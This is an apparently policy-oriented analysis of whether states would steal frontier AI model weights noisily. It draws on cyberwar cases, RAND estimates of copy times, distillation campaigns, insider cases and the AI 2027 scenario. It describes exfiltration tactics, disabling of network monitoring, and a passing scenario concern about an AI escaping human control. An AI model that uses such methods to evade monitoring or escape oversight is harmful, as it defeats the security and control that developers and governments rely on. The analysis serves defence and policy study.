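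*The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) reports that such access quickly became less valuable once the bombing started. The cameras showed where people normally went, but people under attack stop following their routines. About four hours in, Iran's government shut down the country's internet, which it also does during domestic unrest.

Around the time the bombing began, someone used a popular Iranian prayer app to send messages urging soldiers to lay down their weapons. Uren thinks Israel had compromised the app mainly for intelligence, since the app asked for users' locations. If so, Israel gave up a useful spying tool to spread propaganda, just as the tool was about to lose much of its value. This is the clearest sign in these cases that a state becomes less careful as its access shrinks.

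The United States also became more open about its role. Its top general told reporters that American operations in space and cyberspace had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors. Uren notes that such a detailed official admission was new.

The Modern War Institute suggests that Iran avoided a spectacular attack on American infrastructure because deaths could have increased public support for wider strikes. So some penalties apparently still mattered to Iran in the middle of a war. But restraint can't explain Iran's limited results against Israel, since the two countries were already exchanging missiles. The Modern War Institute attributes those results mostly to a lack of prepared access. CSIS says airstrikes and the internet blackout may also have damaged Iran's ability to attack.

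CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* predicted that the February strikes would start a new phase of cyber escalation, and some figures seem to support this. Israel's cyber chief counted 4,800 Iranian attacks, up from 1,600 in June 2025, according to The News International's *Israel accuses Iran of ‘intensifying’ cyberattacks after US-Israeli offensive* (2026). But the 2025 war lasted 12 days, while the fighting in 2026 lasted more than five weeks, and the totals don't separate operations that accepted detection from those that tried to avoid it.

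Iranian-linked cyber operations against Israel rose by 15% after the truce of 8 April, according to the security company Check Point, cited in La Nueva España's *Irán intensifica con IA la guerra cibernética contra objetivos críticos* (2026). Attempts against American targets fell, and experts thought the hackers might have switched to quiet spying.

### Does a cyberattack lead to escalation?

A state has less reason to fear exposure if the victim is unlikely to respond with force. Researchers have studied this with war games, surveys and records of real conflicts.

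Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist, examined six crisis games played at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. This suggests that fighting makes officials less restrained, although players in a game don't face real consequences.

In a survey experiment published in 2019, Schneider and Sarah Kreps found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a hack than against a conventional attack, even when the effects were similar. American leaders might react differently.

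In *Invisible Digital Front*, also from 2019, Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of cyberattacks and physical violence in Ukraine and Syria. They found that hacking had little or no effect on the fighting, and that hackers struggled even to respond to battlefield events. The data predate the 2022 invasion, so they don't cover Viasat. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cyber Wars That Weren't* similarly concludes that cyberattacks in more recent conflicts involving Russia, Hamas and Israel caused only tactical disruption and didn't spark escalation. It is a commentary comparing a few cases, not a statistical study.

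Like the record of penalties, these studies of real conflicts omit cancelled operations, which may include the attacks most likely to provoke a violent response. Escalation from a cyberattack is also hard to detect when the two sides are already bombing each other. If the findings hold in peacetime, they weaken the argument that states have less to lose from exposure during a war, because the fear of a violent response should have been small even before the war.

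### Destruction and theft

Most of the noisy operations above destroyed or disrupted something. A bank notices when its data is gone, so a state that orders such an attack has to accept detection. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a state that steals data can still try to stay hidden. Its willingness to do damage openly is therefore weak evidence of how carefully it would copy a file.

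Several wartime thefts became public because the thieves published what they took. Handala posted the names and personal details of about 190 people it linked to Israel's military or government. Tehran Times claims that the group sat "silently" inside an Israeli research institute for years before releasing the institute's emails. Nobody has verified this, but if it is true, even hackers who wanted publicity stayed hidden while they were copying. The Nobitex theft was conspicuous, but the thieves didn't want to keep the money. None of these cases shows a state rushing to copy secrets that it wanted to use itself.

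Higher stakes and shrinking access could still make a thief hurry. If a victim may disconnect its network within hours, as Iran did, a spy who has been copying files slowly has good reason to take everything at once, provided the files will still be useful after the access is gone. The diplomatic argument applies less well to theft from a company whose government is at peace with the thief's, because that government can still cut off trade, talks and diplomatic relations.

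## Why might AI model weights suit a single noisy theft?

Model weights are better suited than most state secrets to a thief who wants only one copy. This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that any government has planned such a theft.

### What the thief gets

A thief can finish copying model weights because they are a finite set of files, whereas a spy in a ministry needs continued access to collect the new memos officials write every day. The files also contain the result of most of the developer's spending. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

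A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. Copying also leaves the original in place, so a thief has a real chance of staying hidden, and one who copies the weights noisily gives up that chance for speed.

A thief who has copied a model's weights can still use them after the theft is discovered. A company can quickly change stolen passwords, and a source inside an organisation stops being useful once her employer finds out about her. Issuers can freeze some stolen cryptocurrency, but a developer can't change or freeze weights on someone else's disk. It could stop offering the model, but that would hurt only its own customers.

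The thief also needs no further access to run the model. A stolen copy runs on the thief's own machines, where the developer can't see the questions or close the account, as it can with users of its paid service. RAND thinks a thief who doesn't know the model's basic structure might be able to infer it from the weights.

In the Axelrod-Iliev model, what a thief loses by burning a tool depends on V, the tool's future value. If the thief wants nothing more from this developer and couldn't use the tool elsewhere, V is zero. The theft is then worthwhile even if it is certain to destroy the tool, provided the gain exceeds the expected punishment. The argument for a noisy theft therefore depends heavily on the thief having no further use for the tool.

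### How long the copying takes

RAND wrote in 2024 that some frontier models already took up a terabyte or more, and it expected them to grow. The table uses 3 terabytes (TB) as an example file size, which is 3,000 gigabytes (GB) or 3 million megabytes (MB).

| Size of the copy | At 1 GB per second | At 10 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 TB, the whole file | 50 minutes | About 3½ days |
| 0.75 TB, a quarter of the size | 12½ minutes | About 21 hours |
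| 0.3 TB, a tenth of the size | 5 minutes | About 8 hours |

The smaller sizes reflect two warnings from RAND. A model still performs decently when each of its weights is stored in only 4 bits, a quarter of the space if the original uses 16. Many models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which process any given piece of text, so even 25% of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file's size. This is a safety margin, and nobody has shown that a tenth would be enough for a thief. Shrinking the model before copying it would take time and computing power inside the victim's network.

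If a developer cut the connection after 37 minutes, the time Tether took to freeze its coins in the Binance theft, a thief copying at 1 GB per second would already have about 2.2 of the 3 TB. At 10 MB per second, the thief would have only about 22 GB. Limits on outgoing data could slow the copying so much that it would take months or years.

Before copying the weights, the thief must gain access to them, which could take months. Being noticed during that time could end the operation, so a noisy theft would probably begin quietly, as the Bybit and Binance thefts did, and become noisy only when the copying started.

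### What the thief may not get

Chips are the most obvious problem. The standard version of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so it would take 38 of them to hold a 3 TB model and more to run it well. A large state can easily get that many, but it would need far more to run thousands of copies for its intelligence services or research laboratories.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates in *Our latest work* that smugglers brought computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. China could therefore run a stolen model at a substantial scale, although it would have to take chips from other work. A poorer state might get much less use out of the same weights.

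The thief may also lack the tools around the model, such as the software that runs it efficiently and the "harness", code that helps it use other programs and work through long tasks. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), describes some of these techniques as relatively cheap and straightforward to implement. Good engineers could probably rebuild much of what is missing, but the developer would have a head start.

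**Encryption** could make the stolen file useless. RAND recommends encrypted storage even at the lowest of its five security levels. But the key is tiny compared with the weights, and the developer has to decrypt the weights somewhere to run the model, so an intruder with the right access may be able to take both the key and the weights. An intruder who noisily copies the file without the key has to break in again, when the developer is already on alert.

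A thief in a hurry may also have no time to check whether the file is genuine. RAND suggests planting fake weights that raise an alarm when opened, although it notes that many experts think such traps don't work. Quiet preparation would help the thief with the keys, the tools and the decoys, which is another reason to expect the thief to be noisy only at the end.

### How quickly does a stolen model lose its value?

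Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. The leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

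Losing first place doesn't make a model much less useful. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI, so seven weeks of progress adds only about 2 points. A stolen model's value depends more on what the thief could have used without stealing anything.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on its overall index by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By that measure, a model stolen on its release day would have a free equivalent after about four months. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

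Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. A theft now would probably save China closer to four months than seven, because Chinese users can also download open-weight models.

On these figures, a thief would do better to act fast. Copying 3 TB at slightly under 300 kilobytes per second would take four months, and by then the thief could probably download a model just as good. A noisy theft that took an hour or a few days would get the model while it was still ahead.

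The same figures also give the thief a reason to keep its access. If a model goes stale in months, the thief will want the next one as well. Suppose a noisy theft is certain to deliver one model, worth 1, and always ends the thief's access. A quiet theft succeeds with chance q, and a failure also ends the access. After a success, the access has a 0.5 chance of lasting until the next model, which is also worth 1, and the thief discounts that future gain by 0.9. The value of the quiet method is then:

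V = q × (1 + 0.45V), so V = q / (1 − 0.45q)

With these invented numbers, this is more than 1, and the thief should stay quiet, if each quiet copy's chance of success, q, is above about 0.69. If the thief wants only one model, the 0.45 drops out and the quiet method can never do better than the certain noisy one.

A noisy theft makes the most sense when the thief expects one model to matter much more than its successors. That might be an unreleased model that is unusually good at AI research, because it could help the thief build better models of its own even after other models had overtaken it. Or the thief might need the model for an operation in the next few weeks.

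A model's public lead is an imperfect measure of its usefulness. A model that can translate intercepted messages doesn't get worse at translating when a better model comes out. A stolen model loses more of its usefulness in direct competition, for example if the thief uses it to attack networks that a newer model helps to defend.

Detection can also make the stolen copy less valuable. The developer still has the model and, once it knows about the theft, can look for weaknesses that would help others defend against the thief's use of it. A thief who plans to use the model against the developer's country therefore has some reason to hide the theft even after copying the weights.

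### Why insights favour a quiet spy

AI developers also have secrets that are not in the weights, such as algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a better way to clean training data or a change in model design that makes training cheaper.

Some insights take only a few sentences to explain, while others take tens of thousands of lines of code. They can be in documents, slides, chat messages and researchers' memories, and an employee can reveal one in casual conversation. The experts in the study considered human spying the most serious threat, but thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords or careless former employees.

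A thief also never has everything, because AI companies keep finding better methods. According to the report, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The advantage from a discovery can last anywhere from weeks to years. A spy who stays in place can learn about each discovery, and can ask a researcher why an approach failed, which the company may never have written down. A noisy raid collects only what is on the machines that day, and afterwards the company is likely to restrict access and watch its staff more closely.

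Code and design documents can also suit a single noisy theft. They are files too, usually much smaller than the weights, so an intruder who has already accepted detection might as well take them. The weights themselves can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains from then on. They use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who learned this method before its publication could have made all its later language models much more useful, but would still have needed chips, data and skilled engineers to train them.

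A state with a strong AI industry may value a steady supply of insights more than any single model. If it already has sources inside a developer, a noisy theft of the weights could lead investigators to them. A state that has no such sources, or too little talent to use what sources report, has less to lose from a noisy theft.

### What changes if secrecy isn't required?

Most of RAND's 2024 analysis of state attackers assumes the theft is meant to stay secret. Its feasibility scores reflect both willingness and ability. Accepting detection may make an attacker more willing, but not more skilled. RAND publishes only the combined score, so readers have to infer from its comments which routes such an attacker would be more likely to use.

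A state that accepts detection might steal the weights physically. RAND says that people consider physical theft riskier than hacking because the chance of getting caught is higher and the penalties are often heavier. It adds that investigators can more easily trace an armed break-in to its sponsor, because the people involved need a lot of training and resources. Being traced matters less to a state that doesn't mind being identified, but its agents could still go to prison and the situation could still escalate. RAND also lists a military takeover of a data centre, which it expects to provoke significant retaliation. A state's willingness to be identified doesn't change that expectation, because a takeover couldn't be kept secret anyway.

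Insiders may also become more dangerous if a state accepts detection. RAND advises developers to tell employees that their use of the weights is monitored, partly to deter theft. An employee who plans to leave the country right after copying the weights has less reason to care about monitoring. The state would lose its source inside the developer, but it might accept that if it needed only one copy.

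Other routes stay about as hard as before. It is sometimes possible to infer data from a computer's power use or sound, but many experts think these signals carry too little information to leak a full set of weights. An attacker might also try to reconstruct the weights from the model's answers to a huge number of questions. RAND's experts ranged from calling this very easy to calling it obviously infeasible. Asking the questions openly might speed it up, but the developer could then close the accounts. (Distillation, which trains a substitute on the answers, faces the same problem.)

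RAND also expects the large size of frontier models to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. Against a thief who doesn't mind being noticed, monitoring helps only if someone can act before the copying is finished.

A state that accepts detection still loses a valuable exploit, but this loss may be shrinking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. If defenders are finding hidden flaws faster, a flaw in a state's stockpile has lower Persistence, and the state has less reason to save it.

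RAND says its analysis understates the danger in countries whose governments use their intelligence services against companies on their own soil. Developers there would find it much harder to protect their weights. The government controls the local police, so it has less need to hide a theft from them.

A change in states' willingness to accept detection could also affect which defences a developer needs. RAND generally recommends a defence starting from the lowest grade of attacker for whom the attack it counters scores above 1 on a five-point scale. Suppose an attack scores 1 for ordinary state operations (OC4) and 2 for top-priority ones (OC5). If accepting detection raised the OC4 score to 2, a developer would need the defence against OC4 operations too. However, the scores are for attacks on an average technology company with basic security, so they don't predict how an attack on a well-defended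 AI developer would go.

Accepting detection could also increase the number of possible attempts. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but describes OC5 operations as a handful. If some thefts need OC5 resources mainly because the thief has to stay hidden, an OC4 team might manage them noisily. Nobody has tested this, and it may apply to very few thefts, because the extra resources also provide rare exploits and access built up over decades.

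## What has already been taken from frontier AI developers?

By early December 2026 no government or developer had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. Most publicly known cases involve Chinese companies allegedly copying American models by querying them on a huge scale, or insiders and hackers accessing developers' documents, code and messages.

### What the silence shows

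Quiet thefts can go unnoticed for years, so the lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that no quiet theft has occurred. By the time anyone discovered one from 2025, the stolen model might be long out of date.

The silence is better evidence against a noisy theft, because a developer would probably notice someone copying terabytes in a hurry. But the developer might not tell the public. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares on the stock market, which gives them a reason to avoid embarrassment. A government that knew of a theft might also keep quiet to protect its sources. A failed noisy attempt would be even easier to keep private.

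The developers' denials don't settle what has been taken, since each covers a single incident. The claims on the other side don't settle it either. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both companies, is "90% sure" that Chinese spies are inside them. The article offers no evidence for this, and a spy at either company might still have no access to the weights.

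### Copying a model by questioning it

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer can copy part of the stronger model's ability this way without access to that model's weights.

The main official accusation comes from an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

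The advisory says DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, but it lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and another model, V3. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. This possible mistake doesn't undermine the whole accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on every item in the list.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 accounts, and named DeepSeek and Moonshot among the companies responsible. In a September report, it attributed a much larger campaign to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). OpenAI linked a smaller campaign partly to Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*,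 which also gives Anthropic's figures for Moonshot.

| Accuser | Suspected operator | Period | Volume | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several Chinese companies | Reported February 2026 | Over 16 million exchanges | About 24,000 |
| Anthropic | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges | More than 3,500 |
| Anthropic | Moonshot | Ten days | Almost 300,000 requests | 5,380 |
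| OpenAI | Partly people linked to Moonshot | Peaks on 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 requests | Over 4,000 |

These counts come from the accusers, and outsiders can't check them. Volume is also a poor measure of what the copiers gained. The campaign against OpenAI sought the model's "protected reasoning", its internal record of working through a task, which could be more useful per request than an ordinary answer. OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and wasn't sure that a single group was behind them. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model and attributes them to changes in the model's design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

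### Is distillation a noisy operation?

The Alibaba campaign certainly looks like an operation that accepted detection. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If about 3,500 accounts were active on the peak day, each averaged about 850 exchanges, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. The agencies tell developers to look for this kind of constant use, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

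The operators also seem to have planned for detection, since the advisory describes systems that automatically switch to another route when a developer blocks the first. In the Axelrod-Iliev model, this kind of access has high Stealth because it remains usable after being noticed. An operator who loses an account can open another, so losing one is a much smaller setback than losing a zero-day.

The companies apparently also carried on after being named. Moonshot continued after Anthropic accused it in February, if Anthropic and OpenAI are right about its later activity. On 23 July the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions over "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks", and the campaign against OpenAI peaked over the next two days. The operators may have planned those peaks before he spoke, but his threat evidently didn't stop them.

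Even so, distillation differs from a noisy state theft. The accused are commercial companies, and they got the models' answers through accounts, often fraudulent ones, without breaking into the developers' networks. They may have broken OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, which restrict the use of the models' answers to train competitors, but The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* points out that distillation itself isn't illegal. These companies risk losing their accounts, which is much less than a government risks when it orders a break-in.

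The companies also worked to disguise their requests by removing identifying details and using a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to hide where the requests came from. Moonshot's alleged network averaged only about six requests per account per day, which looks much more like ordinary use than Alibaba's traffic. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and kept the answers as training data, so many of the questions came from ordinary users.

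American developers restrict access from China, so the companies needed a false identity to get any answers at all, much as North Korean hackers need one to pose as recruiters. Unlike someone copying weights, the companies also needed access for weeks or months. Their disguise therefore doesn't show that they feared being named. Their behaviour suggests they accepted losing individual accounts while trying to keep the campaign going.

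There is much less evidence about the Chinese state. Reuters, in an article for The Straits Times, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Government documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but didn't tell companies to distil American models. American officials complained to Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July, so Beijing knew of the accusations by then. Even if it let the companies continue, that doesn't mean it ordered them to distil the models.

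At those meetings Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official. In public, Beijing has called the accusations groundless. Distillation is common practice, and the American agencies also call it legitimate and useful, so the dispute is over permission, the use of false accounts, and scale.

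### What happened to the companies?

The developers responded mainly by blocking the campaigns and making them harder to repeat. OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the July campaign by the 28th. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic later stopped users from editing the history of a conversation and separated its models more strictly. The American agencies recommended going further by giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them, so that a company training on those answers would be paying for poor data.

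The safeguards may have had some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, but that is a single anonymous source, and large models often run late for other reasons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such safeguards mostly slow updates to existing models, because developers use the copied answers to refine a model after its basic training.

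No sanctions had followed by mid-October. Zhou writes that Washington had put none of the companies on the Entity List over distillation. (American firms generally need a licence to supply anyone on that list.) No listing over distillation seems to have been made public by early December either. The sanctions on five Chinese companies in October concerned a former Google engineer.

A new American rule that took effect on 19 November could hurt some of the same companies more than the safeguards do. It requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Some operators already providing the service must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to a person familiar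 with the company. But the rule is about access to American chips, so it isn't a punishment for distillation.

The accused companies had therefore lost accounts and perhaps some time, but no government had publicly penalized them for the distillation itself. That fits the generally mild punishment of state hacking. It may also reflect doubt about whether the companies had broken any law.

### Insiders and intruders

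Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is the only person convicted in any of the main cases. The Justice Department accused him in 2024 of stealing more than 500 confidential files containing AI trade secrets while he secretly worked for two companies in China. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026. Reuters, in the NDTV article on OpenAI's security, says he stole on behalf of China, but the department said in 2024 that he wanted to enrich himself and the two companies. It is unclear how much the Chinese state directed him, if at all.

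On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in a conference room used for leadership meetings and government briefings. Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, of planting it. OpenAI says it used AI to identify him. Staff then put a camera in the room, and it allegedly filmed him checking behind the television.

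The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors said he had booked a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia, though his lawyer says he booked it before the investigation and isn't a flight risk. He is charged with illegally intercepting conversations, not with acting as a foreign agent, but Reuters reports that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. In November prosecutors alleged that he was affiliated with the Saudi government and had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). A court has since released him on bond (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

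OpenAI found no files on the device's memory card. In October, before prosecutors made the further allegations about files, it said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Nothing in those allegations suggests that the files were weights.

Outsiders have also broken into OpenAI's systems. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4 from the company, which says the hacker reached only internal Slack channels open to all staff. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. They told OpenAI, which says the repository doesn't contain weights.

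Anthropic had a similar intrusion in October. People working for the startup Cathedral tried for a few days to break in and failed, but its AI agents then succeeded in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached sales, personnel and IT systems, including meeting transcripts and messages. Anthropic says they didn't reach source code or weights, that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. A same-day response would stop most spies from keeping long-term access, but might come too late to stop someone copying the weights.

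No government has publicly attributed any of these intrusions to a state's hackers. The cases show that getting inside a leading developer isn't especially rare, but reaching its weights may be much harder than reaching its messages. The insiders allegedly sought documents and conversations, which fits the argument that spies are well placed to collect insights.

### Do free and copied models make theft unnecessary?

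A thief who only wants particular skills can train another model on a frontier model's answers, a method called distillation, instead of stealing its weights. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 training examples to improve one of Alibaba's models. Distillation is cheap, and a company caught using it may lose only some accounts. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up as much as they had, though two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor.

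The best open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, which further reduces the need to steal weights. Moonshot says Kimi K3 still trails the top American models overall but beats some of them at certain tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

But distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. It also works only on models the copier can query, so a state that wanted an unreleased model would still have to steal it. If frontier developers get better at blocking distillation, stealing weights becomes more attractive, even for models already on sale.

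The supply of free models may shrink as well. On 16 October China proposed adding 40 technologies, including AI models, to its export controls and began requiring companies to register exports of them, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It isn't yet clear when publishing weights would count as an export. Strict rules would matter little to Beijing, which could still get models from its own companies, but would leave other governments fewer alternatives to theft.

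## What do published scenarios say about a noticed theft of weights?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights, so the only detailed accounts of such a theft are hypothetical. The fullest is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which follows an invented American developer, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI gradually takes over AI research. In the scenario, China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, and the White House soon finds out.

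### A theft planned to work once

In mid-2026, Chinese intelligence agencies in the story believe they can steal OpenBrain's weights with help from their spies, but perhaps only once, because they expect OpenBrain to detect the theft and tighten its security. China's leaders must decide whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk losing the chance. Real cases almost never show a government weighing detection so openly before it acts.

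This is the Axelrod-Iliev problem for a tool that can be used only once. The story's numbers allow a rough estimate of when waiting makes sense. In early 2026, stealing Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. By January 2027 its successor, Agent-2, can triple the pace of OpenBrain's research. If China could get the same benefit, the extra speed from Agent-2 would be four times as large (200% against 50%), so waiting would make sense if the route in had more than a one-in-four chance of staying open. But Agent-1 kept improving and could double the pace of research by January. A thief who could already steal that version would need at least an even chance of the route staying open to justify waiting for Agent-2. Both estimates leave out discounting and whatever China could have done with Agent-1 in the meantime.

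China waits and succeeds. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails, because it has waited too long and hasn't infiltrated the right places.

AI 2027 describes the theft as a series of "smash and grab thefts (meaning fast but non-covert)". The thieves get into the servers using the administrator access of an insider, who may be willing, coerced or unaware. They copy out the model, about 3 TB, in roughly 25 parts, and the active phase takes less than two hours. Early in the morning, an AI system that monitors network traffic flags an unusual transfer. OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House, and the signs of a state operation are unmistakable.

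The term "non-covert" is a little misleading, because Chinese intelligence has been secretly inside OpenBrain for years by then, and the attackers still disguise their transfers or disable the monitoring during the theft. They need to stay ahead of the defenders for two hours. After that, it matters much less who knows about the theft.

In the theft scene, the attackers have fooled or disabled the live monitoring, yet a monitoring system raises the alarm. These can both be true if the alarm came late, but the story leaves out how much of the model had been stolen by then and whether anyone could have cut the connection. Officials and OpenBrain don't agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres until August, and they do so mainly because they fear an AI might escape human control.

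### What being noticed costs China

The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and makes preventing further thefts their first priority. The President also authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but these do no serious immediate damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power into a heavily protected zone with no outside connections. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

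This response is much harsher than the real one to Salt Typhoon, when Washington sanctioned one contractor and shelved a wider plan. The difference is plausible within the story because, shortly before the theft, the administration moves AI from fifth to second on its list of priorities in response to Agent-2's hacking ability. But the reaction is fictional, so it isn't evidence about whether a real president would put a stolen model ahead of a trade truce.

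None of these measures recovers the stolen model. DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain shrinks from about six months to two months by August. The security supplement by Dean, one of the scenario's authors, gives more figures on the gains and losses. In the table, "speed-up" means how much faster AI makes a company's research on better algorithms.

| Estimate | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
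|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain staff with access to key secrets | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Those leaking to China | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenBrain's research speed-up | 2× | 5× | 25× | 1,000× |
| DeepCent's research speed-up | 1.5× | 4× | 10× | 200× |
| DeepCent's speed-up lost to sabotage | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |

DeepCent's speed-up is 75% of OpenBrain's before the theft and 80% in April, then falls to 40% by August and 20% by December. China would presumably have done worse without Agent-2, but the theft doesn't keep it close to OpenBrain for long. In August, China has only half as much computing power as OpenBrain, and OpenBrain keeps building better models.

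The table also shows China losing most of its sources. In August the American government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the last Chinese spy, who had already passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. From then on, China has to train its own models. The theft is only partly responsible for the loss of sources, because OpenBrain can also manage with fewer people who know its secrets as AI does more of the research. The number of spies is a guess that started from an estimate of how many there were among the most important people on the Manhattan Project. Still, one would expect a loss like this if a noticed theft of weights disrupts the covert collection of insights.

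The heaviest punishment in the story comes late. Dean expects both countries to sabotage each other covertly at first, because a hidden bug can slow a rival for weeks or months, and to become more willing to do so openly later, because tensions are already high. A Chinese leader who considered only February's failed cyberattacks would therefore have underestimated the possible retaliation for the theft.

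By August, China's leaders are discussing what to do about their growing disadvantage. The doves suggest another attempt to steal the weights, perhaps by physically getting into a data centre, while the hawks want action against Taiwan. In that debate, a theft that everyone would notice is the moderate option. A government that thinks it is choosing between theft and war may accept far more exposure than one choosing between theft and doing nothing.

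### How soon would Washington know?

The supplement says the US government would probably learn of the theft "within a month". That is consistent with an alert on the same morning, but also with one several weeks later. In the second case, DeepCent could spend those weeks getting the model to run before anyone retaliated, and investigators would find the theft harder to trace.

The scenario's one-month figure comes from a poll of ten participants in an online forecasting session in January 2025. They gave a 46.9% chance that the government would find out in under a month if a state stole frontier weights from the United States in 2027. Dean raised the estimate slightly because officials in the scenario are paying close attention to AI.

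The poll participants' estimate covers every kind of state theft, including quiet ones. People would probably notice a fast, open theft sooner than the average one, so the poll neither undermines nor supports the scene in the story. The same participants gave only a 32.8% chance that Washington would urgently raise security to the highest level within six months if it learned that China had stolen an AI with a perfect score on a well-known set of hacking problems. Dean's timeline allows twelve months for that increase in security.

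At an earlier workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030. Two disagreed and four were neutral. Dean describes the people polled as security professionals, but the data are unpublished, and people who attend workshops on AI security may worry about theft more than colleagues who don't. The smaller poll's results include decimal places, which imply more precision than ten people's guesses can support. None of these questions covered whether the thief would try to stay hidden.

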